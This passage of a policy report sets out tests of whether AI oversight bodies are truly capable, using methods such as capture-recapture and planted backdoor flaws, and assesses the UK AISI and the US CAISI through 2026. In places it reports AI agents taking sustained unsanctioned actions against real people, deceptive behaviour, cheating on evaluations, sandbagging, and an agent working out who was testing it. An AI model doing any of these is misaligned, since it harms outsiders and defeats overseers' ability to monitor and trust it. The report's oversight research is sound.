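Britain's National Audit Office, which checks public spending on behalf of Parliament, advises regulators in *Measuring influence on outcomes* to trace the links from costs and inputs through outputs to outcomes, and then to identify how much they influenced those outcomes. Even well-established regulators find this hard. In 2019 the office examined the regulators of water, energy, communications and financial services. It concluded that all four were improving how they measured their protection of consumers but had "further to go to do so in a meaningful way" (Loveday,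 2019, *Regulators can't prove they give value for money says spending watchdog*). These regulators could at least draw on bills, complaints and service records, whereas an AI institute has no comparable stream of outcomes to measure.

These methods are useful, especially the demand to show influence, but they leave out much that matters for AI. They don't include hiding a fault to see whether inspectors find it. They were designed for regulators with legal powers over licensed companies, so they put little weight on whether a company would hand over what the regulator wants. They also look mainly at the past. At a UK parliamentary hearing, a witness from the National Audit Office said it usually chose its studies by the risk to value for money, and the committee's chair asked whether that meant looking in the "rear-view mirror". Newer models may overtake a frontier model before a review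 of that kind is finished.

### Tests for the five oversight tasks

The tests below require evidence that an office engaged in compliance theater would have trouble producing. Each test appears beside weaker evidence that such an office could easily supply.

| Task | Test | What an imitator can show instead |
|---|---|---|
| Get access | Does the body get what it asks for when the company would rather refuse? | Signed memoranda, number of models received |
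| Test | Does it find serious problems that the developer missed? Does it find flaws that someone has planted? | Number of evaluations run, size of the technical staff |
| Judge | Do its dated forecasts come true? | Risk reports too vague to be wrong |
| Act | Has a finding changed a release? | Number of recommendations issued or accepted |
| Learn | Does it publish its own errors and correct them? | Annual reviews, general "lessons learned" |

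A body may have passed a test, failed it or never faced it. For example, an institute hasn't faced the access test if no company has ever wanted to refuse it access.

### Access when a company objects

A memorandum of understanding is easy for a company to sign. Under early US agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, NIST would receive major new models before and after release. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the testing and left out some frontier companies. The text of such an agreement doesn't show whether testers got a model two months or two days before its launch.

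A log of what the body requested, what it received and how long that took would be better evidence. The most informative requests are those that burden the company, such as requests for a version of the model without safeguards, records of internal incidents, two more weeks of testing when the launch date is already set, or access to models that the company uses only in-house. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which proposes a system of outside audits for AI developers, points out that companies might deploy certain dangerous systems only internally, where tests of public products would never reach them.

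A log with no refusals can mislead, because staff who expect to be turned down may stop asking. A reviewer can check for this by working back from the body's conclusions to what its staff needed to see to reach them. If staff vouched for the safeguards on an in-house model without requesting access to it, they were relying on the company's word. Where a body has legal powers, the reviewer should also check whether it has used them against an unwilling company, and whether the company's answer came early enough to matter.

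### Finding what the developer missed

*Frontier AI Auditing* reports that pre-deployment testing by the UK institute and the US center identified safety issues that developers then fixed before release. This is better evidence of capability than any count of evaluations, since the testers evidently found something worth fixing. It doesn't show how many issues they missed, which nobody can count directly.

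Ecologists face the same difficulty when they estimate how many fish are in a lake. In a method called capture-recapture, they catch some fish, mark them, put them back and later catch a second batch. If a third of the second batch is marked, the first catch was probably about a third of all the fish. Software engineers adopted the method in 1992 to estimate how many faults remained after an inspection, according to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*. The faults each inspector finds count as one catch, and a fault that two inspectors both find is like a marked fish.

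The following example uses invented numbers. A developer examines its new model and finds 40 flaws. An institute examines the same model and finds 30, of which 12 are also on the developer's list. The estimate is

total flaws = (developer's findings × institute's findings) ÷ findings in common

= 40 × 30 ÷ 12 = 100.

The institute found 12 of the 40 flaws on the developer's list, or 30 percent. If those 40 are a fair sample of all the flaws, the institute's 30 findings are also about 30 percent of the total, so there are about 100 flaws. Together the two lists contain 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different flaws, which leaves an estimated 42 unfound.

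This estimate is rough because the two sets of findings have only 12 in common. Epidemiologists adjust for small samples by adding 1 to each of the three numbers and subtracting 1 from the result, as in *Acute hepatitis C infection among adults with HIV in the Netherlands*. Here, that gives about 97 flaws, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 65 to 129, so the institute's catch rate could be anywhere between 23 and 46 percent.

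Now suppose that all 30 of the institute's findings are among the developer's 40. The simple formula gives 40 × 30 ÷ 30 = 40 flaws in total, so none seem to remain. The institute appears to have caught 75 percent of the flaws, up from 30 percent, although it has told the developer nothing new.

Two different histories could explain these figures. The model may have 40 flaws, all found by the developer, and the institute may have found 30 of them independently. Or the model may have 100 flaws, and the institute may have read the developer's draft system card, rerun its tests and confirmed 30 of the results. In that case, 60 flaws remain undiscovered. The overlap is the same either way, so it can't by itself distinguish thorough testing from copying.

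The formula assumes that the two searches are independent, meaning that a flaw's presence on the developer's list makes the institute neither more nor less likely to find it. Copying breaks this assumption, and so do milder habits, such as using the same benchmarks or looking for the same obvious flaws. These all increase the overlap, so the formula underestimates the total number of flaws and overestimates the institute's catch rate. A sensible division of labor has the opposite effect. If the institute deliberately avoids what the developer has covered and the lists share only 3 flaws, the formula gives 400 flaws and a catch rate of 7.5 percent, even though the institute found 27 flaws that the developer missed.

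Experience with software suggests that underestimates are the usual problem. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, note that software work doesn't fully meet the method's assumptions and that the estimates of remaining faults are too low. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* found that no version of the method was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors, and a developer and one institute make only two. Adding a third list also makes it possible to check whether the lists depend on each other, which can't be done with two. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* therefore strongly recommends using at least three sources to count cases of disease.

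False alarms in one list also inflate the estimated total, as the computer-checked mathematics paper *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) shows. If 6 of the institute's 30 findings were false alarms, and none of those 6 were on the developer's list, the total in the first example would fall from 100 to 80. So someone has to confirm each finding before calculating the total. They also have to record how serious each flaw is, because the formula counts a rude answer and a recipe for nerve gas equally.

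Blind testing prevents the institute from copying the developer's findings. The institute receives the model without those findings and gives its own to a third party before the two sides compare them. But evaluators with similar training and tools may still miss the same problems, and a blind test won't expose those.

Planted flaws can distinguish real oversight capability from compliance theater. Someone outside the testing team alters a copy of the model, for example by training it to drop its safeguards whenever a harmless-looking phrase appears, and then counts how many such flaws the team finds. Radar operators were once tested similarly, with artificial aircraft on their screens that kept them alert and let their superiors measure how many they spotted. In the 1970s, programmers did the same with deliberate bugs.

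Suppose, in the invented example, that an outsider plants 20 flaws that are not on the developer's list. The institute should find about 15 if its catch rate is really 75 percent, and none if it only copies the list. Bad luck is an unlikely explanation for finding none, because even an institute with a catch rate of 15 percent would have only a 4 percent chance of missing all 20.

Testing assessors with planted flaws is informative only to the extent that those flaws resemble real ones, and nobody knows what an undiscovered flaw looks like. Still, such tests are practical. AISI, the UK institute, has used an "auditing game" to evaluate ten methods for detecting sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs worse than it can. An assessor could also plant flaws in an open-weight model without any company's permission.

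### Forecasts that can fail

Judging what a test result means involves predicting what will happen outside the test. Before a release, an institute might write that there is an 80 percent chance that someone will publish a working way around the model's safeguards within 90 days, a prediction anyone can check once the 90 days have passed.

The Brier score is a standard way to grade such forecasts. It is the average squared difference between the probability the institute gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. An institute that gives 80 percent to five events, four of which happen, scores (4 × 0.04 + 0.64) ÷ 5 = 0.16. A forecaster who knows nothing and always answers 50 percent scores 0.25. Comparing the institute's forecasts with the developer's own is a harder test, particularly on questions where the two disagreed, because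 agreement could again be the result of copying.

A good warning may lead the company to fix the problem, so the predicted harm never arrives and the forecast looks wrong. The institute can avoid being marked down for this by stating what it expects if the company releases the model unchanged. Catastrophes are too rare to supply a track record, so the institute has to forecast nearer events, such as when a model will first complete a certain kind of attack in a simulation. Skill at forecasting these events may not carry over to catastrophes, but an institute that lacks it has given nobody a reason to trust its warnings about catastrophes.

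Few oversight bodies publish forecasts that can be scored, but published trend lines serve nearly the same purpose. AISI reported in 2026 that recent models had exceeded its earlier trends for the length of cyber tasks that models can complete on their own. Because AISI had published those trends, outsiders can see that extending them would have underestimated the pace of progress.

### Changing a release

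Oversight bodies that want to show influence often count their recommendations or report the share that companies accept. A body can easily raise that share by recommending what companies already plan to do. There is stronger evidence of influence when a finding leads a company to delay, change or withhold a particular model that it would otherwise have released as it was.

The last condition is the difficult one, because a developer that fixes a flaw after an institute reports it might have found the flaw the following week anyway. Dated records of the planned launch, the version the institute tested and the version customers received help show whether the report prompted the fix, as does the size of the change. A company can easily reword a paragraph in a system card, but with a month's delay it would lose money and possibly its lead over a competitor.

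An effective overseer might have few such cases to show. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that developers who expect an independent review may invest earlier in safeguards, in which case they would fix the problems before the reviewers arrived. This is plausible, but an ineffective overseer could explain an empty record the same way. One could test the explanation by comparing what a developer does before releases it expects an outsider to examine with what it does before its other releases.

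A changed release also doesn't prove the finding was right. An institute could insist on a pointless safeguard, and the company might comply to avoid a dispute. A record of changes is convincing only alongside evidence that the institute finds real flaws.

### Publishing errors

Most organizations publish lessons learned, but these tend to be too general to embarrass anyone. An admission is useful when the oversight body identifies a specific judgment or action that was wrong and explains how it discovered the mistake and what it changed. The admission is more useful if the body later checks whether the change worked.

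An oversight body concerned only with appearances would have every reason to keep quiet about incidents in its own testing. In 2026 AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its routine cyber evaluations had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organizations. It then published posts on its security changes, the work that remained and why the model had behaved as it did.

An accident is in one respect easier to admit than a bad judgment, because an accident with outside victims may become public anyway, whereas a model that an oversight body wrongly judged safe may cause no visible harm for years. The most persuasive admission would be of an error that no outsider was likely to discover. A body can also routinely look for such errors by retesting models with newer methods a year after passing them.

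### When the science has no answer yet

An oversight body may have excellent staff and still be unable to tell whether a model is safe. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates where this happens for red teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behavior. Suppose testers send a model 520 prompts, the number in the AdvBench benchmark, and get no harmful answers. They want to know whether the model gives harmful answers at some known rate or at half that rate.

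If the bad model would answer harmfully once in 100 prompts, the clean result is strong evidence against it: a tester who had thought the two models equally likely should now put the chance that they have the bad one at about 7 percent. If it would do so once in 1,000 prompts, the chance falls only to 44 percent, and at once in 100,000 it stays close to 50 percent. More prompts help, but Kaur shows that even 100,000 of them can't halve the odds of the bad model if its rate of harmful answers is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Nobody has measured whether the worst misuse, such as help with a biological weapon, is that rare, but if it is, no benchmark of feasible size can rule it out.

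Kaur proposes using better attacks instead of more prompts. If an attack would succeed 90 percent of the time against an unsafe model and 10 percent of the time against a safe one, a single failure provides as much evidence as roughly 4,400 clean prompts when the unsafe model misbehaves on one prompt in 1,000. But if the attack succeeds 90 percent of the time against both, a failure doesn't help the tester tell which one they have. A body that advertises how often it breaks through safeguards has therefore shown skill at attacking, but outsiders also need to know how often its attacks succeed against safe models.

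The calculation treats the trials as roughly independent and the scoring as fixed. Kaur adds that a valid inference also requires the test to resemble real use and good behavior to carry over to situations the test didn't include. Both conditions are harder to meet with frontier models. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, which can make a score too high. It also found that measured capabilities change when an agent is allowed more computing, so a low limit can make a score too low. In another AISI experiment, an agent inside a sealed test environment worked out which organization was running the test. A model that can do this could in principle behave differently when it is being tested.

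A capable body working under these limits says which harms its tests could have detected and at what rate. Without that information, "We found no help with biological weapons" is a weak statement. The body can also say what would settle the question, such as access to the model's inner workings, and what the company should do in the meantime. Claiming uncertainty can also be theater, since an institute that calls every question uncertain never has to confront anyone. One sign of honest doubt is that the institute gives firm answers about common harms and admits doubt about rare ones.

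When skilled staff admit that a question about a risk can't be answered, they deserve credit for their skill, but their institute still doesn't have oversight capability for that risk. The public is no better protected from it than if the staff were unskilled.

### When the work is secret

Nearly all of these tests need information that oversight bodies often withhold, sometimes for good reason. The British technology trade association techUK (2024) reported in February that the UK institute would publish selected results but keep the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation. A developer that knows the evaluation questions can train its model on them, which is an example of Goodhart's law. Oversight bodies also withhold information that concerns weapons or belongs to the developer.

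Secrecy has drawbacks too. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) accepts that publishing a metric can make it easier to game, but argues that outsiders who don't know the metrics don't fully understand a system. Secrecy also hides any incompetence in an oversight body.

An oversight body can release some evidence of its capability without revealing its tests. It can publish how many access requests companies refused, or what share of planted flaws its staff found. It can also lodge a sealed forecast with a court or an audit office, which opens it after the event. A few legislators with security clearance can read the full record and report whether the body passed. They would need technical staff of their own, since otherwise they would be checking paperwork in the way Power described.

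Many secrets also need to be kept only temporarily. Once a company has retired a model and testers have replaced the questions they used on it, the risk of gaming is mostly gone, though details about weapons may have to stay secret. An oversight body can commit in advance to a date for publishing the rest. If it has made no such commitment and no cleared outsider has examined its work, its skill is unknown, and ministers have no basis for citing its approval as assurance that a model is safe.

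## What can the UK AI Security Institute do, and what can it not?

The UK institute is a good first case for these tests because it can't easily blame its failures on a lack of money. Bloomberg has described it as the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). It has also had to work without the newest models from one of its main suppliers, which few oversight bodies have had to do in public.

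### Money, staff and hiring

The Spending Review of June 2025 allotted the AI Security Institute (AISI) £240 million over several years, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. In October 2026, the government added £120 million for testing, research and technical standards, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). About 200 people work at AISI, more than 100 of them in technical jobs, according to its June 2026 job advertisement, *Director AISI*.

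AISI's computing power is harder to determine. The annual report of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2026) lists the launch of Isambard-AI, a national supercomputer in Bristol, among the year's achievements. But researchers across the country use that machine, so its size doesn't show how much computing power AISI's testers get. The amount matters because testers with too little computing power can underestimate what a model can do.

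Ordinary civil service hiring would have been a serious obstacle for AISI. Departments normally have to appoint people through fair and open competition, but the specialists AISI wanted were used to starting work about a week after applying. The Civil Service Commission, which regulates this hiring, can legally exempt appointments when the needs of the civil service justify it. According to the Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026), AISI asked for help in 2024, and the two worked out a system of "class approvals". The Commission let AISI fill a small number of posts without the usual competition, provided that the posts were of an agreed type and candidates went through several technical and behavioral interviews. It monitored the results and allowed more posts as AISI's reporting improved. Other organizations now use the same system.

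This is the reverse of isomorphic mimicry. AISI identified a standard procedure that would have kept it from doing its job and got permission not to follow it. But such exemptions are meant for hiring specialists for a fixed period, so AISI has to keep replacing people who know how its tests work.

The pay is unusual too. In June 2026 the institute offered £230,000 to £240,000 for a research chief and was prepared to seek a way around the civil service's nationality rules, according to its job listing *Chief Research Officer*. The director, an equal co-leader responsible for policy, national security and operations, would get at most £162,500. Even the director general for AI and emerging technology, a more senior official, had a pay scale that stopped at £174,000, according to Civil Service World's *DSIT offers £174k for AI and emerging tech DG*.

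AISI still pays less than the private sector, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri note, so it has to attract staff in other ways. It advertises "direct access to advanced AI models and the authority of the British state". If companies stopped sharing their models, AISI could lose staff as well as test results.

AISI's leaders have had close ties to the center of government. A former director, Ollie Ilott, had been deputy principal private secretary to the prime minister. Jade Leung was AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser at the same time. She gave up both full-time jobs at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons and became the institute's vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Both co-leader posts had been advertised in June, so AISI was replacing much of its leadership within a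 few months. Computer Weekly reported that, according to a minister, the institute would also become part of the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet.

AISI is close enough to ministers to be heard, but ministers also want things from the companies it tests. The October package that increased AISI's funding included a new biosecurity laboratory, which OpenAI and Anthropic will support with up to £200 million in credits for using their models. That support gives the government a reason to avoid a quarrel with either company, though it doesn't show that AISI has softened any finding.

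### The technical record

AISI's most widely used product is Inspect, free open-source software for building and running evaluations. It lets testers give different models the same tasks under the same conditions and score the results. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes use it, as do independent evaluators, including some in the US. This adoption is better evidence of AISI's skill than the number of evaluations it has run, because specialists with their own deadlines would soon drop a tool that didn't work. But evaluators who use the same tool may miss the same problems, so their agreement on a result is weaker evidence than agreement between evaluators who use different tools.

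In April 2026 AISI reported on the hacking skills of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. The model did somewhat better than its predecessors on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the attacker breaks into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text, and significantly better on simulated attacks that require many steps. The second result is more worrying because a real intruder has to get through a sequence of obstacles.

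Such a result is more useful alongside AISI's comparison of open-weight and closed models. If open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking by four to seven months, then a model that hacks about as well as Mythos Preview should have become available for anyone to download between August and November 2026. AISI didn't present this as a forecast, but defenders could have planned around it, and anyone with the right tests can now check it.

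Evidence that AISI finds flaws in unreleased models comes mostly from the government. In March 2026 Narayan, the AI minister, told Parliament that AISI had identified a "large number" of vulnerabilities and that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic had fixed them before release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, citing the department's annual report, put the number in the dozens. Neither claim shows how serious the flaws were or how many the developers had already found. A developer could settle much of this by listing in its system card the flaws AISI reported and the changes it made in response.

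### The access dispute of 2026

AISI depends on American companies, and in June 2026 the US government showed how quickly it could cut off their foreign users. In a House of Lords debate that month, a peer said President Trump had given Anthropic less than 90 minutes to block anyone who was not a US citizen from using two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The minister replied that the models were by then unavailable everywhere, including in the US. AISI had already tested both, so its work was not affected.

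In September, Anthropic announced Mythos 5.1 and did not give it to AISI. The company limited the model to a set of US organizations and said it was working with the US government to widen access. On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. A senior official told Politico that the US government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. The official also gave a blunter reason: "Because they're American companies." A British official confirmed the report the next day.

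Stan wrote that Anthropic appeared to have complied with the request but declined to comment. OpenAI also declined to comment, so it is unclear how it responded. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute lacked access to Anthropic's model.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision and that American developers could again give AISI early access without coming into conflict with it, according to a Reuters story in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Neither the companies nor Trump's representatives immediately responded to Reuters.

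Cavanaugh and Camilleri say AISI regained access after 17 days, but that is the time between the two newspaper reports. Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 before the first report, so the interruption was probably longer. A study of long-term trends can wait 17 days, but even that delay can be serious for a pre-deployment test, which may lose any chance to influence the release.

The dispute showed that AISI's access depends on the consent of the companies' government, as well as on the companies' goodwill, which is what people usually emphasise. Anthropic held the model back even though it was not hostile to oversight. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling on governments that same month to "pace the frontier". Washington's reasons for changing its mind are not on the public record, so we cannot know whether Britain could get the same result next time.

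A British law would have helped less than it might seem. Anthropic would have had to weigh a legal demand from the British government against a request from the White House, and most of its interests are in the US. Regulators usually threaten to keep a product off the market, but Mythos 5.1 wasn't on the British market. Legal powers are more useful against a company that wants British customers for its model.

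### Should the institute have legal powers?

The strongest argument for giving AISI powers comes from a case in which it did have access. In the June debate, another peer said the institute had found ways around the safeguards on Fable 5 and Mythos before their launch, including flaws that could let users extract instructions for making dangerous substances. The peer said Anthropic had released the model regardless, and that AISI should have a statutory power to delay or prevent such launches. The minister didn't dispute this account. She said AISI had tested the models and the government had advised companies and regulators on how to protect themselves.

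The US government then took the models off the market. One peer understood that it had acted because of security flaws, but nobody in the debate established whether these were the flaws AISI had found. AISI's testing had not stopped the models from being launched, while the US government could withdraw them within hours.

The campaign group ControlAI went further, arguing in 2025 that AISI should become a statutory body that would license frontier developers and prohibit certain model capabilities, such as unauthorized self-replication. It said the government had already promised to put AISI on a statutory footing. According to Westminster Brief, the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds told ministers that AISI's pre-release analysis had not prevented the chatbot Grok from producing more than 3 million sexualized images. The Grok case is a weaker argument for giving AISI powers, because the institute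 concentrates on threats such as weapons and cyberattacks, and Britain already has an online safety regulator.

Ministers have defended the voluntary approach by pointing to the access it gives AISI. In the Lords, the minister said developers respected AISI and that this "is why it has early access". The worry about legal powers is that a company facing possible sanctions would let its lawyers decide what to share. AISI would get the documents it had a right to but lose the informal conversations in which engineers mention what bothers them. The September dispute doesn't refute this reasonable fear, but it does weaken the case for keeping the approach voluntary, since cooperation broke down without any law to provoke it.

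A second worry is that legal powers would overload AISI's staff. Cavanaugh and Camilleri call the technical staff AISI's most critical asset and warn against overstretching them with additional jobs such as funding research. AISI already does this on some scale, having awarded more than £27 million to over 60 teams through its Alignment Project. Legal powers would create more work than that. A regulator has to justify its demands, treat companies consistently and defend its decisions in court, and the same hundred or so specialists would have to supply the evidence. This could become premature load bearing, where an organisation is given more than it can yet handle. Parliament could give the powers to a separate regulator and leave AISI as its scientific adviser, but the regulator would still need people who understood the advice.

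Cavanaugh and Camilleri would rather AISI depended less on early access. They suggest that it help set the requirements for private firms that evaluate AI. The UK's national accreditation body could then certify those firms. The government would first have to widen AISI's mandate, and the proposal wouldn't give anyone the power to stop a launch.

The government has moved slowly toward legislation. In a letter to a parliamentary committee on 23 September, Narayan (2026) said only that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions" under consideration. Two weeks later, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described a government struggling to agree on how far rules should go. Later that month, the government proposed a clause that would allow inspections of AI companies and tests of their systems. This would address the complaint about access,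 but a right to inspect does not include the power to stop a release.

By the end of November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, was speaking with more urgency. He gave a committee of senior MPs four principles for an international agreement: human control, transparency, independent verification and the use of AI for good. According to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), the verifiers might work inside the companies' laboratories. Burnham added that people at leading developers, including Anthropic, had told him governments needed to intervene. If so, companies may resist legal powers less than ministers have feared, although a developer can sincerely want global rules and still object to a British official delaying its launch.

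Burnham also read aloud from a letter he had just received from AISI. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, written on 29 November, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026) told him that companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. The two directors stressed their uncertainty but believed that, unless something changed, models could improve "faster than the ability to oversee and control them". Existing safety methods had "significant limitations", and there was no reliable proof that they would work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

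### The institute's results on the five tasks

AISI gets access when companies and Washington are both willing to give it. In the only well-documented case where they were not both willing, in September 2026, AISI failed to get it. The long list of models AISI has tested can't offset that failure, because the test of access is whether AISI gets what it asks for when the other side would rather refuse.

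AISI is strongest at testing. Other evaluators rely on its software, and if the peer's account is right, Anthropic's safeguards should have blocked the flaws in Fable 5. How much AISI misses is unknown. It doesn't publish the full scope of its methods because its work is sensitive, but it could still publish the share of planted flaws it catches.

The November letter is candid, but its judgments are hard to score. It says AI "could" outrun human control but gives no probability or date, so almost any outcome would be compatible with that claim. AISI does better when it publishes measurements that results from later models can contradict, as it did with its trend lines for cyber tasks. It has the data to forecast the next six months with probabilities, and de Zoete and Burnikell could have included a few such forecasts in their letter.

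AISI can get a flaw fixed when the developer agrees that it needs fixing. According to the peer's account of Fable 5, AISI couldn't delay a release when the developer disagreed, and it has no legal power to do so now. Its letter helped persuade a prime minister to seek international rules. That is real influence, but a respected university laboratory might have the same kind. Until the government can act on its findings, AISI is better described as an excellent adviser than an overseer.

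The Institute has a good record on learning. When it disclosed the unsanctioned incident in its own cyber testing in August 2026, it also reported "novel and potentially deceptive" behavior by models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (2026). It did so even though it needs both companies' cooperation. The incident reflects less well on its monitoring, because the agents' actions were sustained, which means nobody stopped them at the start.

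AISI had an earlier sign that its test environments were less secure than their designers intended. In April it published the experiment in which an agent worked out who was testing it. Despite the staff's countermeasures, the agent also identified one of its human operators and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research. The agent obtained information but didn't attack outsiders, so the experiment was not a warning of the August disclosure. AISI deserves credit for publishing both. To show that it has learned from them, it would need to repeat the experiment with its improved defenses and publish the result, even if the agent succeeds again.

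## Is the US testing center gaining or losing capability?

In June 2026 the US government took two of Anthropic's most advanced models off the market within hours, which no British minister could have done. The government's testing center seems to have had little influence on the decision, even though its staff had apparently tested one of the models a few days earlier. US officials can stop a release without having to consider the advice of the government's AI experts.

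### Money and staff

For fiscal year 2026, which ended on 30 September, Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the US center. The center also had a $10 million loan, spread over fiscal years 2025 and 2026, from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances federal IT projects. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, therefore estimates the center's 2026 budget at about $15 million.

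The two years of the loan are now over. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) reported that the center was allocated $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its UK counterpart's budget. Unless some of the loan is left or Congress provides more for 2027, the center has a third less to spend than it had in the summer. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the UK institute has more than three times as many staff as the US center. The UK institute employs about 200 people, so the US center probably has fewer than 70.

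The administration has asked Congress for more money for the center in 2027. IFP puts the request at $27 million, while *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) shows the center's budget rising from $11 million to $28 million. But the same request would cut funding for NIST's laboratories from $843.9 million to $729.2 million, and NIST had already lost more than 700 positions by early 2026, according to CyberScoop's *NIST officials detail impact of staff cuts on encryption and other priorities* (2026). These cuts could affect the center, which works with other parts of NIST to write its guidelines.

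To judge whether these sums are enough, IFP estimated what it would cost the center to do the jobs the administration has already given it. Most of these jobs come from the AI Action Plan, a White House strategy of July 2025. IFP talked to people at leading evaluation organizations, then estimated the staff, computing and contracts each job would need. A "limited" center, which could run basic evaluations and write baseline standards, would cost $26 million a year. An "equipped" center, which could do all the assigned jobs, would cost $84 million.

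Most of the cost is staff. IFP assumed a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington in 2025, and multiplied it by 1.8 to cover the other costs of employing someone at NIST. That comes to about $350,000 per technical employee. At this rate, the $10 million appropriation would pay for 28 people and leave nothing for computing.

In the equipped version, the largest item would be developing evaluations and standards, at $24.6 million. Running evaluations and monitoring the field would take $13.7 million, sharing findings and shaping international standards $10.2 million, and bringing experts into government $3.5 million. These four items total $52 million, and the other $32 million would pay for leadership, support staff, overhead, outside contracts and computing.

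IFP wants the center to grow, and its cost estimate is rough. It applied one pay rate to all staff, which overstates the cost of administrators and understates that of senior researchers. It set computing at 8 percent of staff and overhead costs, or less than $6 million a year, which looks low for a body that has to run frontier agents on long tasks. Still, the estimate gives some idea of how much funding the center needs. The 2027 request would pay for roughly the limited center, and the current appropriation covers less than 40 percent of it.

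### The events of 2026

In April, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became the center's director. The White House removed him four days later, reportedly in part because of its antipathy toward Anthropic. Chris Fall succeeded him.

On 5 May the center signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before and after release, as Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026) records. The agreements allow developers to hand over models with reduced safeguards or none. Later that month the Commerce Department removed the details of the agreements from its website without explanation. Outsiders lost one of the few descriptions of what the center could ask for, though the removal doesn't show that the agreements had ended.

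On 2 June President Trump signed an order that gave the most sensitive testing to other agencies. The order directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency to build a classified process for measuring how well models can hack. The NSA's director decides which models exceed the threshold, and the government then asks developers to provide those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to selected "trusted partners". NIST describes the center's own mandate as leading unclassified evaluations.

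A week after the order, news broke that the administration had told the center to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading systems, according to Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*.

The Commerce Department, the center's parent, was formally responsible for the June decision on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Transformer describes the decision as the outcome of a "war of influence" among people close to the president, including former AI adviser David Sacks, chief of staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and several business leaders. Officials reportedly briefed Fall on the model's technical abilities, and he later held technical meetings with Anthropic, but Bessent and Wiles pressed the Commerce Department to work with the company on restoring access. The center had only a minor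 role when the administration delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT 5.6.

The center may have mattered more than it appears, because this account relies partly on anonymous sources and a technical briefing can influence officials without anyone mentioning it afterwards. But the evidence so far doesn't show that the center's findings changed a release in either case.

Fall resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The center has had no permanent head since, and the director of NIST runs it alongside his main job. The center took its present name in the autumn. In early October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, with Bessent and Vice President JD Vance among its members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).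 News emerged in November that the White House had asked the center's officials to report informally to one of its own offices.

An informal reporting line doesn't change the organization chart. The center is still part of NIST, which is part of the Commerce Department, so a congressional committee that wants to know why the center did something would naturally ask the commerce secretary. But if the White House gave the instruction, the secretary might not know the reason.

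### What the center still publishes

NIST lists several publications from the center since the reported halt, including assessments of the Chinese models GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. The center has also issued practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation, and drafted guidance on measuring "uplift", the extra help a model gives someone trying to do harm. It is taking public comments on the draft until February 2027. None of the publications is a named assessment of a current American model. Even before June, though, the center's recent public assessments had mostly concerned Chinese developers, so the halt may have changed the public record less than the headlines suggested.

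CAISI's reports on Chinese models are good evidence of its skill. Its 21-page *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) finds the model about as capable overall as an OpenAI model released six months earlier, and similar in hacking to an Anthropic model only four months older. Anyone can download GLM-5.2 and repeat such tests, so a careless result would be easy to expose.

The center tested Kimi K3 with the UK institute. Their joint report, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), came out on 23 July, a week after the model's release and a few days before its developer planned to publish the weights. In one test, models had to turn 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser into working attacks. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, in which an attacker can run any code on the target. The best models reached it on an average of 20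 flaws.

In another test, models tried to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, so the testers concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own. They also listed ways the test was easier than real life, such as having no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The testers were careful both in running the test and in judging the results.

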